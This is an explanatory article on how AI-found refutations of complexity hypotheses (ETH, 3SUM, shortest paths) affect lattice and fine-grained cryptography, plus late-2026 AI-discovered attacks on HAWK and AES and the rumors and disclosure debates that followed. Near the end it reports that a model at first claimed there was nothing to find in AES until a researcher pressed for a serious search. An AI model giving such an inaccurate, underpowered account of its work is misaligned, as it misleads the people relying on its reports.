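The refutation could still matter if somebody could turn a 3-SAT algorithm into a lattice algorithm. The 2017 theorems don't do this, because they translate formulas into lattices and an attacker would need the reverse.

For a general lattice, the reverse translation needs many variables. Checking a candidate vector in 400 dimensions takes about 160,000 multiplications, one for each entry of the basis. Even on the very generous assumption that each multiplication needs only one variable, OpenAI's algorithm would take about 2^66,700 steps by Aaronson's simplified version of its running time, compared with 2^117 for the sieve.

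Algebraic structure allows a more compact translation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses it to get further than any other published work on the question. The paper is dated 21 November, and the cryptographer Nigel Smart lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from himself. It assumes the main theorem behind OpenAI's algorithm and derives a subexponential running time for some versions of Ring-LWE, the one-block form of Module-LWE. In the basic case, each unknown is 0 or 1 and the errors lie in a narrow range. The paper does not claim a practical attack, and it calls the sizes at which the underlying algorithm becomes useful "astronomical".

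CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions "slightly subexponential-time attacks on structured lattices" that use the refutation. It distinguishes these attacks from Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which does not use the refutation. It also says that Anthropic reported no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with an ordinary computer.

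The refutation has come closer to ML-KEM than to AES or RSA, because it has had a consequence for a family of problems that includes the one behind ML-KEM. That consequence is purely asymptotic, describing what happens as the blocks grow without limit. The blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA always have 256 unknowns, and a higher security level means more blocks.

Some kinds of LWE can be solved in subexponential time without involving 3-SAT. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), published in September, a month before the refutation, gives an algorithm for unstructured LWE whose errors are very small compared with the modulus. It runs in time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)). If the constant in the exponent is 1, that is about 2^280 at n = 512, far slower than the attacks that designers already allow for. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

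### The evidence that lattice researchers lost

Nobody used the lower bounds to choose a key size, but they did matter. Lattice reduction solves exact SVP inside its blocks, so a much faster algorithm for exact SVP would speed up the best attacks on ML-KEM. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote that a 2^(n/log n)-time algorithm would be enough to break the weakest schemes in practice. At n = 400, that is about 2^46 steps, which a single computer could manage.

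ETH implied that no 2^(o(n)) algorithm exists for exact CVP, and Gap-ETH implied the same for Euclidean SVP. These results gave lattice researchers a second source of confidence. A 2^(o(n)) algorithm for CVP would have produced one for 3-SAT, so every failed attempt to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT was also evidence that CVP was hard. The refutation of ETH removed that evidence. No lattice researcher seems to have published a comment on the loss.

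The remaining evidence that lattice problems are hard is the record of attempts to solve them. Miklós Ajtai, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar published the first 2^(O(n)) algorithm for SVP in 2001. Between 2008 and 2016 researchers reduced the exponent of the heuristic sieves from 0.415n to 0.292n, but it remained proportional to n. In 2017 Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz asked, half seriously, whether people should worry that this progress would continue, and wanted a theorem to rule it out. No theorem now rules out any subexponential running time that would endanger the standards.

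A subexponential lattice algorithm would not necessarily be useful, though. If an SVP algorithm had the same exponent as OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm and a constant of 1, it would take about 2^423 steps at n = 400, far more than the sieve takes.

### Hardness results that do not need ETH

Other hardness results for lattices assume only that P ≠ NP, including two from 2026. Ajtai showed in 1998 that Euclidean SVP is NP-hard, but his reduction used randomness. In 2017 Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz wrote that removing the randomness "would be a major breakthrough". By August 2026, *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026) had done so. *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓ_p Norm with p>2* (2026) proved hardness for much larger approximation factors, but not for Euclidean length.

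In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2 August 2026), the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen welcomed an OpenAI result on the hardness of approximating CVP, which did not require a "unique games-like conjecture". A manuscript by Song, dated 7 August, proves that approximating Euclidean CVP within a factor of N^(1/2−ε) is NP-hard for every small ε > 0, where N is the lattice's rank. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (Gao, 2026) explains the proof and makes it more efficient.

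Song's theorem comes close to the largest factors for which theorists expect NP-hardness to hold. Gao notes that NP-hardness for factors a little above 0.37√N would imply NP = coNP, meaning that every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. The factors in Regev's theorem are larger than √N, so the hardness of LWE probably can't rest directly on NP-hardness.

These theorems also can't replace the ETH bounds, because the translations make the problem far bigger. In Gao's improved version, when the approximation factor is N^(1/4), a 3-SAT formula with n variables and clauses in total becomes a lattice of rank N, where N is about n^32. Even if 3-SAT took 2^n steps, the theorem would imply only that CVP takes at least about 2^(N^(1/32)) steps. The theorem rules out polynomial-time algorithms, assuming P ≠ NP, but it would still allow one that takes 2^(√N) steps.

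The 2017 translation is much more efficient, and theorists can combine it with a weaker assumption than ETH. The obvious candidate is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Brunner and colleagues' proposed replacement. If it is true, no algorithm solves exact CVP in time 2^(n^α) for any α below 1, which rules out 2^(√n). The hypothesis would still allow the 2^(n/log n)-time algorithm that Aggarwal and colleagues warned about, because that running time grows faster than 2^(n^α) for every α below 1.

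## Research cryptography that assumed exponential or fine-grained hardness

Some research schemes relied on assumptions that AI models disproved in October 2026. Most belong to fine-grained cryptography, in which an attacker's work is only a fixed power of the honest users' work. The others assume one-way functions that take fully exponential time to invert. No widely used product relies on any of these schemes. Lattice cryptography also lost some supporting evidence that month, but its security proofs never assumed ETH.

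### Merkle's puzzles

The oldest fine-grained scheme was also one of the first ideas in public-key cryptography. Ralph Merkle devised it in 1974, as a student at Berkeley, and published it in 1978. It lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

Alice prepares n puzzles. Each contains a serial number and a random key, encrypted with a cipher so weak that anyone can break it in about n steps. She sends all the puzzles to Bob in random order. Bob picks one, breaks it and tells Alice its serial number, and she looks up the key that goes with it. The eavesdropper hears the serial number too but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so she has to break puzzles until she finds it. That takes about n/2 attempts of n steps each. Alice and Bob therefore each do about n steps, while the eavesdropper does about n².

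If n = 2^30, Alice and Bob each need about a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The eavesdropper needs about 2^60 steps, or 36 years on the same computer, but a machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would finish in just over a second. For the eavesdropper to need 2^128 steps, n would have to be 2^64, and Alice and Bob would then each need almost 600 years. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a key exchange based on discrete logarithms, with a far larger gap between the users' work and the eavesdropper's, and practical systems used that approach instead.

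Merkle's puzzles don't depend on ETH. They require only that nobody can break the weak cipher much faster than by guessing, and the evidence for that is of the same kind as the evidence that AES is secure.

Theorists returned to small gaps like Merkle's because these might survive even if P = NP. No one-way function would then exist in the usual sense, but an attacker might still need n² steps where honest users need n. *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026), a student project at MIT, asks whether meaningful cryptography is possible if the stronger assumptions fail. Theorists have tried to derive such gaps from standard conjectures that certain problems take n² or n³ steps, but those conjectures are about worst cases, and cryptography needs average-case hardness.

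### Orthogonal vectors after SETH

One of these conjectures, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, is about vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1. Two such vectors are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors, whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to some vector in the second. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm lowers this exponent by a fixed amount, provided the vectors are somewhat longer than log n.

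SETH implies this conjecture, by a construction that Ryan Williams published in 2005. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates it with a formula on four variables:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

We split the variables into two halves, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. For each setting of a half, we write a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if that setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. With x₁ false and x₂ true, the vector is (1, 0, 0), because this setting satisfies every clause except the first. With y₁ true and y₂ false, it is (0, 1, 1). These two vectors are orthogonal, so each clause is satisfied by at least one half, and the combined setting satisfies the formula. If y₁ is false instead, the second vector becomes (1, 1, 0). Both vectors now have a 1 in the first position, so neither half satisfies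 the first clause.

A formula with 60 variables gives two lists of 2^30 vectors, and comparing all pairs takes 2^60 steps, as many as exhaustive search. An algorithm that needed only n^1.9 steps for lists of n vectors would find a solution in about 2^57 steps. For N variables, it would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which SETH ruled out.

A reduction turns formulas into lists of vectors, so a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have refuted SETH. The refutation of SETH doesn't give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, because nobody knows how to turn lists of vectors into short formulas. The conjecture that no such algorithm exists is still open, but the best-known argument for it no longer holds.

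In November, Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another conjecture that implied a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture for longer vectors. In its simplest case, the input is n points with some groups of three marked, and the problem is to find four points such that every three of them form a marked group. Trying all sets of four takes about n^4 steps, and Fischer's algorithm takes about n^3.99999. He credits the result almost entirely to AI and notes that the method is closely related to Anthropic's refutation of ETH.

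Satisfiability still gives the conjecture some support. Williams's construction works for clauses of any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open. Zhou proposes relying instead on a July 2026 hypothesis about specially constructed formulas whose clause length grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, though few people have had time to test it. Both hypotheses give support for vectors considerably longer than log n, but neither by itself supports the conjecture for the shortest vectors it covers. Researchers are still using the conjecture. In November, *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (2026) derived limits on data structures from it.

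### The refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

Two other standard conjectures are false. On 5 October, three weeks before the refutation of ETH, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for all-pairs shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

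Claude's algorithm decides, for each link in a network, whether the link is part of a triangle. This problem has no obvious connection to 3SUM or shortest paths, but theorists had shown years earlier how to translate both into it, in order to argue that finding triangles must be hard. Because of those translations, an algorithm that finds triangles faster than expected also solves 3SUM and shortest paths faster than expected, which refuted the two hypotheses.

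The algorithm counts triangles by multiplying matrices. Multiplying an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix produces N² entries, but the translated problems require only about N²/√D of them. Computing those one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole product with the best earlier method takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than one per entry of the full product. It follows a known recursive method for multiplying matrices but skips every branch that none of the required entries depend on.

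The savings are tiny at realistic sizes. The theorem requires N to be at least D^18, so even for D = 4 the matrices must have 69 billion rows, and D^0.063 is then only about 1.09. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants enormous, although they expect that the exponents can be improved.

Their method doesn't apply to orthogonal vectors, and they explain why that problem may be different. If a list of n numbers contains no three that add up to zero, there is a proof of this that can be checked in only about n^1.5 steps. For orthogonal vectors, nobody knows a kind of proof that can be checked faster than the problem can be solved. They also found no improvement for k-SUM, the zero-sum problem with k numbers instead of three, when k is 4 or more.

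### Functions that are hard on average

Before these refutations, theorists used all these conjectures to build functions that are hard on random inputs. Ball, Rosen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness* by turning each problem into a polynomial.

For orthogonal vectors, if u is a vector from one list and v a vector from the other, the product (1 − u₁v₁)(1 − u₂v₂)⋯ is 1 if they are orthogonal and 0 if both have a 1 in the same position. For (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), every factor is 1, whereas for (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the first factor is 0. Adding up these products over all pairs gives the number of orthogonal pairs. The resulting polynomial, which Ball and colleagues call FOV, is also defined when the entries are arbitrary numbers modulo a prime, and they proved that it is hard to evaluate when those numbers are random.

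Suppose that some algorithm quickly evaluates FOV on most random inputs. To find FOV's value on a particular difficult input, one can draw a line through that input in a random direction. Every other point on the line is individually a random input, so the algorithm usually gets it right. Along the line, FOV is a low-degree polynomial in one variable, so a fairly small number of values determines it, even if some are wrong. Evaluating this polynomial at the original input gives the value there. An algorithm that was right on three quarters of random inputs could therefore be used to solve every input with little extra work, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture would be false.

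Ball and colleagues defined four such functions. Three of the four have lost every conjecture that they offered in support.

| Function | Hard on average if | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| FOV | the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true | open, but no longer supported by SETH |
| F3SUM | the 3SUM hypothesis is true | false |
| FZWT | the 3SUM or the shortest-paths hypothesis is true | both false |
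| FTC | SETH, the 3SUM hypothesis or the shortest-paths hypothesis is true | all three false |

FTC was meant to be the safe choice because in 2017 it seemed very unlikely that three unrelated conjectures would all fail. All three failed within a single month. FTC may still be hard, because the refutations don't provide a faster way to compute it. It comes from Triangle Collection, the problem of deciding whether every combination of three colors in a colored network appears on some triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that their techniques do not appear to work on that problem, so theorists could assume directly that it is hard.

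FOV has held up better. Ball and colleagues pointed out that it would remain hard even if SETH failed, unless a whole class of graph problems were easier than anyone knew.

The main application was a proof of work, a task that shows someone has spent a certain amount of computing time. Bitcoin's version relies on SHA-256, whereas the hardness of this one would be proved from a standard conjecture. The verifier chooses a random input, the prover evaluates the polynomial, and a short proof lets the verifier check the answer much faster than computing it. The 2017 paper left open whether someone could produce many such proofs together with less computation than producing them one by one. *Proofs of Work from Worst-Case Assumptions* (2018), by the same four researchers, ruled that out under the same conjectures. The assumptions behind the versions based on 3SUM and shortest paths have since been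 refuted, but the assumption behind the orthogonal vectors version has not.

A proof of work needs only a hard task, but encryption needs one whose answer somebody already knows, and Ball and colleagues didn't produce such a task. Nogler and colleagues report that building one-way functions or key exchange from these functions would have contradicted other conjectures that theorists believed.

### Key exchange from zero-weight cliques

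Rio LaVigne, Andrea Lincoln and Virginia Vassilevska Williams got further in *Public-Key Cryptography in the Fine-Grained Setting* (2019) by assuming average-case hardness outright. Their main example is the Zero-k-Clique problem. Each link in a network has a number, called its weight, and the task is to find k points such that the weights of all the links between them add up to zero. They assumed that on networks with n points and random weights this takes about n^k steps, about as many as trying every group of k points.

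They obtained one-way functions and a key exchange from this assumption. The key exchange resembles Merkle's puzzles but uses Zero-k-Clique in place of an idealized cipher. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) describes it as the closest anyone had come to public-key encryption based on a well-understood fine-grained problem. The paper also notes that the gap is only quadratic, however large k is, and that nobody knows whether fine-grained cryptography can do better.

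The assumption is now false in its exact form. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the worst-case hypothesis about Zero-k-Clique for every k ≥ 3, and an algorithm that is faster on every network is also faster on random ones. For k = 3, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9983. On a network of a million points, that would save about 2% of the work if the hidden constants were equal, but they are far from equal. The scheme could instead rely on a slightly smaller exponent, which would make the gap slightly smaller. That would repair the mathematics, but the assumption would be less convincing than before because nobody knows how far the exponent will fall.

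Fine-grained cryptography had another problem before October. Josh Alman, Yizhi Huang and Kevin Yeo proved in 2025 that if one-way functions do not exist, then k-SUM and Zero-k-Clique are easy on average once k is large enough. The proof uses the fact that solutions are easy to plant. With four lists of random numbers, for example, one can pick 5, −2 and 9 from the first three and replace a number in the fourth with −12, so that the four add up to zero. Undoing this means finding the planted numbers. If that became harder without limit as k increased, planting would yield an ordinary one-way function.

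So schemes that need these problems to stay hard for large k would fail if one-way functions don't exist, which is the situation that makes fine-grained cryptography attractive. The 2025 paper on planted orthogonal vectors proposed random instances of that problem and predicted that the same limitation would apply to them, and Nogler and colleagues proved that it does.

They also suggest matrix multiplication as a basis, because theorists know how to convert its worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave the best exponent for multiplying square matrices as just under 2.372, but a month later Fischer gave it as 2.25, citing OpenAI. A function that is hard to invert because matrix multiplication is slow can lose some security each time the exponent falls.

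Another response is to look for lower bounds that don't rely on conjectures, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites the October refutations as a reason to do so. However, such theorems apply only to restricted kinds of computation, in this case circuits with a fixed number of layers, and a real attacker isn't restricted in that way.

### Exponentially hard one-way functions

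ETH itself, rather than SETH or 3SUM, matters most for one-way functions that are very simple but extremely hard to invert. A function is d-local if each output bit depends on at most d input bits, however long the input is. In 2000, Oded Goldreich proposed computing each output bit by applying the same fixed rule to d randomly chosen input bits. He conjectured that the resulting function is likely to be one-way if the rule is suitable. Applebaum's *The Cryptographic Hardness of Random Local Functions* surveys this proposal.

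One rule on five bits, from a family that Applebaum discusses, adds the first three bits to the product of the last two, then outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the output bit is 1. Each output bit of the function takes a handful of operations, and a computer could compute all the output bits at the same time.

When the output is about as long as the n-bit input, the best attacks in the survey take exponential time. Applebaum wrote that one might therefore "strongly" conjecture that inverting some of these functions takes 2^(cn) steps for a constant c > 0. In 2017 he proved that if any exponentially hard local one-way function exists, then Gap-ETH, a stronger form of ETH, is true. Since ETH is false, Gap-ETH is also false, and no such function exists.

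Under the five-bit rule, each output bit rules out 16 of the 32 possible settings of its five input bits, and excluding each one takes a single five-term clause. Inverting the function is therefore a 5-SAT problem with 16 clauses per output bit, and its only variables are the n input bits. Because a local function lacks the gate variables that protect AES, the October algorithms invert it in 2^(o(n)) time, although they still offer no advantage at practical sizes.

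Local functions with longer outputs were already known not to be exponentially hard to invert. Each extra output bit gives the attacker another equation about the same input. Applebaum describes how an attacker with enough equations can start from a string that agrees with the input on slightly more than half of its bits and efficiently correct the rest. To find such a string, the attacker sets most of the bits at random and tries every setting of the others. If the output has n^(1+c) bits for some c > 0, this takes 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) steps for some δ > 0, which is asymptotically faster than the October algorithms.

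The usual definition of a one-way function requires only superpolynomial hardness, meaning hardness against every polynomial-time algorithm. A function that takes 2^(√n) or n^(log n) steps to invert meets this definition. Theorists have shown how to build pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption and digital signatures from any function that meets it.

Superpolynomial hardness is also easier to preserve than exponential hardness when one function is converted into another. Suppose a construction turns a function on n bits into a simpler one on N = n² bits. If inverting the original takes 2^(√n) steps, inverting the new one takes about 2^(N^(1/4)), which is still superpolynomial. If inverting the original takes 2^n steps, inverting the new one may take only 2^(√N), which is less than exponential in N.

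Local one-way functions in the ordinary sense very probably exist. Applebaum and two colleagues showed in 2004 how to encode a large class of one-way functions as local ones, including functions based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices. *Minimizing Locality of One-Way Functions via Semi-Private Randomized Encodings* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2015) summarizes how few input bits each output bit can depend on. Four are enough under fairly mild assumptions, and three are enough if decoding random linear codes is hard. Two are too few, because inverting the function is then a 2-SAT problem, which has a fast algorithm.

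Most of the applications in Applebaum's survey also need only ordinary one-wayness. For example, if a random local function with a long enough output is one-way, there is a local pseudorandom generator whose output is longer than its input by a constant factor. Such a generator would allow public-key encryption that takes only a constant factor more computation than handling the message. The refutation of ETH does not contradict the assumption that these local functions are one-way.

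Nor does it exclude exponentially hard one-way functions that are not local, provided that their circuits need many gates per input bit.

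## Warnings about AI and cryptography that do not rest on the refutation

The refutation of ETH was one of several events in the second half of 2026 that made people doubt their encryption. Some of the others had much more to do with the cryptography people use, but news stories and social media posts often conflated the events, so by early December it was easy to believe that a theorem about 3-SAT had endangered Bitcoin. The table separates published findings, warnings from named people or agencies, and rumors.

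| Date (2026) | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks on HAWK and on seven-round AES | finding |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases 372 results in mathematics | finding |
| 7 October | Justin Drake tells cryptocurrency holders to prepare to move their funds | warning |
| 26 October | OpenAI and Anthropic refute ETH | finding |
| November | Claims circulate about RSA, ECDSA, ring-LWE and P = NP | rumor |
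| 30 November | The title of Anthropic's paper on a quantum algorithm for lattices leaks | finding, published soon afterward |
| 2 December | US agencies warn about discoveries by AI companies | warning |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the discoveries but name no algorithm | warning |
| 6 December | Vitalik Buterin doubts the safety of a curve that Ethereum uses | warning based on rumors |

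### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

In July Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One is on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

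Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but would also remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed the scheme, and the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

The other result is the faster attack on seven of AES's ten rounds. It is still impractical because the attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker. These blocks contain 2^112 bits, billions of times more than the world's data storage can hold. Anthropic stressed that neither attack affects any system in use.

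The same post describes several preliminary results, the most striking of which is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds took 2^86 steps, and the new one finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Improvements to existing attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon were less than tenfold.

Three months before ETH was refuted, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that he considered the HAWK attack much more significant than the one on AES, which he regarded as a modest improvement on work from 2013. He was struck that the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly than anyone had managed before and needed no new mathematics. He expected symmetric ciphers like AES to hold up well. He worried more about public-key cryptography, because it depends on a handful of mathematical problems, and he thought too few people had studied even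 the older ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

### Warnings in early October

Aaronson (2026) called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history, because OpenAI had released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. He added that people seemed to have so far understood almost none of the proofs. Within about a week, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that the release had alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, who worried about what further advances in AI mathematics might uncover.

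On 7 October, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, urged cryptocurrency holders to prepare to move their funds. Moving coins to a new address can protect them against some attacks on signatures if the address hides the public key.

Others in the industry thought Drake was frightening users for no good reason. A cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase described his "bunker mode" warning as "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to a headline on The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026).

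Drake's October warning and The Information's report are very unlikely to have been reactions to the refutation of ETH. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, and OpenAI's manuscript is dated 17 October.

### The November rumors

In November people claimed online that AI companies had broken RSA or proved that P = NP. Other rumors were about ECDSA, the signature scheme that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts, and about ring-LWE, a lattice problem. America 2.0 traced the RSA rumor to October speculation about AI's mathematical results, which turned into anonymous posts in November. The rumor had no named source. Aaronson wrote about it on his blog on 25 November, and the next day *Nature* ran a story headlined "Has AI just cracked Internet encryption?"

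On 25 November, The Defiant found no public confirmation that either company had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. It also reported that the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, doubted that anyone had completely broken the cryptography.

News sites disagreed about what Aaronson believed. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that he had rejected the factoring rumor, while America 2.0 wrote that he trusted what he had heard but had not seen the work. Aaronson described his view more carefully in his own posts later that week than either site did.

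In his dialogue of 27 November, Aaronson said he had specific information about only one theoretical result. He took the other rumors seriously because many earlier rumors of mathematical breakthroughs at the companies had proved true. Three days later he added that he could not trace where the rumors came from.

The result he knew about was Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so the rumor about ring-LWE had some basis. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano cryptocurrency and one of many people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. The title became public when Michael DeBono used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. A hash can only conceal something that is too unpredictable to guess, so his success did not reveal a weakness in the hash function.

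Before the paper appeared, Aaronson concluded from its title alone that ring-LWE and module-LWE were no longer hard for quantum computers. He said the result posed no imminent danger because the algorithm appeared to be slow, the attack requires a quantum computer, and systems that use these lattice schemes generally combine them with something else.

Aaronson's hints made many people angry. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying", and someone demanded that his university fire him. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) denounced "irresponsible rumor mongering" and pointed out that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer. Aaronson replied that readers had asked him directly and he had refused to lie.

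When Recht wrote on 1 December, nobody had confirmed the rumors about cryptography in current use. The first official confirmation of any such discovery came a day later, but it did not show that any particular rumor was true, because it left out which cryptography was affected.

### Official warnings and the companies' confirmation

On 2 December the US government issued two statements. One was a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cybersecurity office (ONCD), according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The agencies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use (SI stands for Super Intelligence). They saw no immediate and widespread threat.

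The other statement, from the NSA alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive ...". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. A weakness can therefore seriously threaten long-lived secrets without endangering most people today.

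Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, also called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Mowshowitz reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said there are worse things than breaking RSA-2048, but the remark doesn't show which system is weak.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their work. Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed" and were no immediate threat to the public. They also said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

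Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent. But OpenAI and Anthropic also announced plans to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, saw the new schedule as a sign of how serious the risk might be. A company's spending is fairly good evidence of what it believes, but not of how much work an attack would take. When Alspach wrote on 7 December, the affected cryptography was still unspecified.

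The companies' statement did not reassure investors. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after it was released but lost the gain the same afternoon. By 6 December it was below $41,000, half its price a month earlier, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Still No Method, and Bitcoin Has Halved* (2026).

### Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation

On 6 December Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that BLS12-381, the curve behind Ethereum's validator signatures, was "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach". Torpey (2026) reports that he was relying on rumors, not a published attack. Buterin said that informal networks of people who knew about the attacks had been early and right before, and that they were now pointing to a serious weakening of elliptic curves, though he did not know how serious.

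Buterin was also frustrated with the people dropping hints. He complained that nobody who knew the facts firsthand would yet "come out and say useful things directly".

The cryptographer Ian Miers replied that this matched what he was hearing, but that his information was third-hand. His reply adds little support, since both may have heard it from the same people. Even if Buterin is right about BLS12-381, ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different curve.

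Earlier that day the Ethereum Foundation had warned about a third curve, BN254, which Tornado Cash and other privacy applications use. In 2016 cryptographers had already lowered their estimates of its security to around 100 bits. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, and they took out more than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million, within roughly three hours. Drake advised people to "assume it is cooked", meaning that well-resourced attackers could break the curve in practice. He linked the warning to the AI companies' findings, but Torpey found nothing public that clearly connected them.

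Charles Guillemet, Ledger's chief technology officer, objected that the foundation had named "no attack, no cost, no security level". Buterin had put BN254's security at about 78 bits. Guillemet thought this number came from CurveSmash, a public challenge site. It had accepted no submitted attacks, and its scores ignored the enormous memory the attacks would need. The Bitcoin network computes about 2^79 hashes in ten minutes, so 78 bits would be alarmingly low if the estimate were sound. However, a step in an attack on a curve takes much longer than a hash, and memory could be the harder limit. Guillemet still considered it legitimate to warn users.

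Neha Narula, who directs MIT's Digital Currency Initiative, guessed that somebody at the foundation had noticed the CurveSmash results and that no company had told the foundation anything privately. She also pointed out that Bitcoin does not use BN254.

### Whether to name the affected algorithms

Buterin's frustration and Guillemet's objection both come from a dispute about how much to reveal. In July Anthropic had already suggested that researchers work out what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. The decision had been easy for HAWK because the scheme was not in use and nothing had to be replaced. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack in July.

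People who want the companies to name the affected algorithms can argue that users need to know which systems to replace first. For example, Bitcoin accounts depend on elliptic curves, not RSA, so a weakness in factoring alone would not affect them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms in their statement, so as Bitcoin's price fell, owners had to guess whether their accounts were at risk.

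Silence also lets rumors spread. According to Ghosts in the Machine's summary, *Wired* blamed the panic more on confusing statements, loose speculation and the silence of senior technologists than on anything the companies had published. The Rupture Brief objected that two AI companies and the officials they consult now privately hold the knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. Outsiders also cannot check the findings, which need careful checking. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the July attack on AES was correct.

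Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had held back its lattice paper once rumors were circulating, since the paper posed no imminent threat. His argument is strong for theoretical results like that one, but weaker for a flaw in a system that people use and cannot replace quickly.

The companies argue that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They have restricted access to the findings, consulted the government on what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Naming an algorithm would show others where to look, even if the method stayed secret.

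Anthropic's account of the AES work suggests that such a hint could be valuable. At first, the model produced reports that there was nothing to find because AES was too well studied. A researcher then sent a few short messages insisting on a serious search, and the model had an improved attack within about a week. Someone who already knew that a particular system was weak would not need to be that persistent.

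But if finding an attack costs only $100,000, other people may find it too, and secrecy protects users for a shorter time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, wrote on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cite her to defend testing their models, but her point is also a reason not to keep the results secret for long.

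They compromise by recommending NIST's post-quantum standards, which tells users what to do without telling attackers what is weak. This works well for a website that can switch to ML-KEM with a software update. It is less useful to bitcoin owners, because Bitcoin has no post-quantum signatures yet. According to Torpey, nine Bitcoin developers promised on 3 December to draft proposals for such signatures by the end of January 2027.

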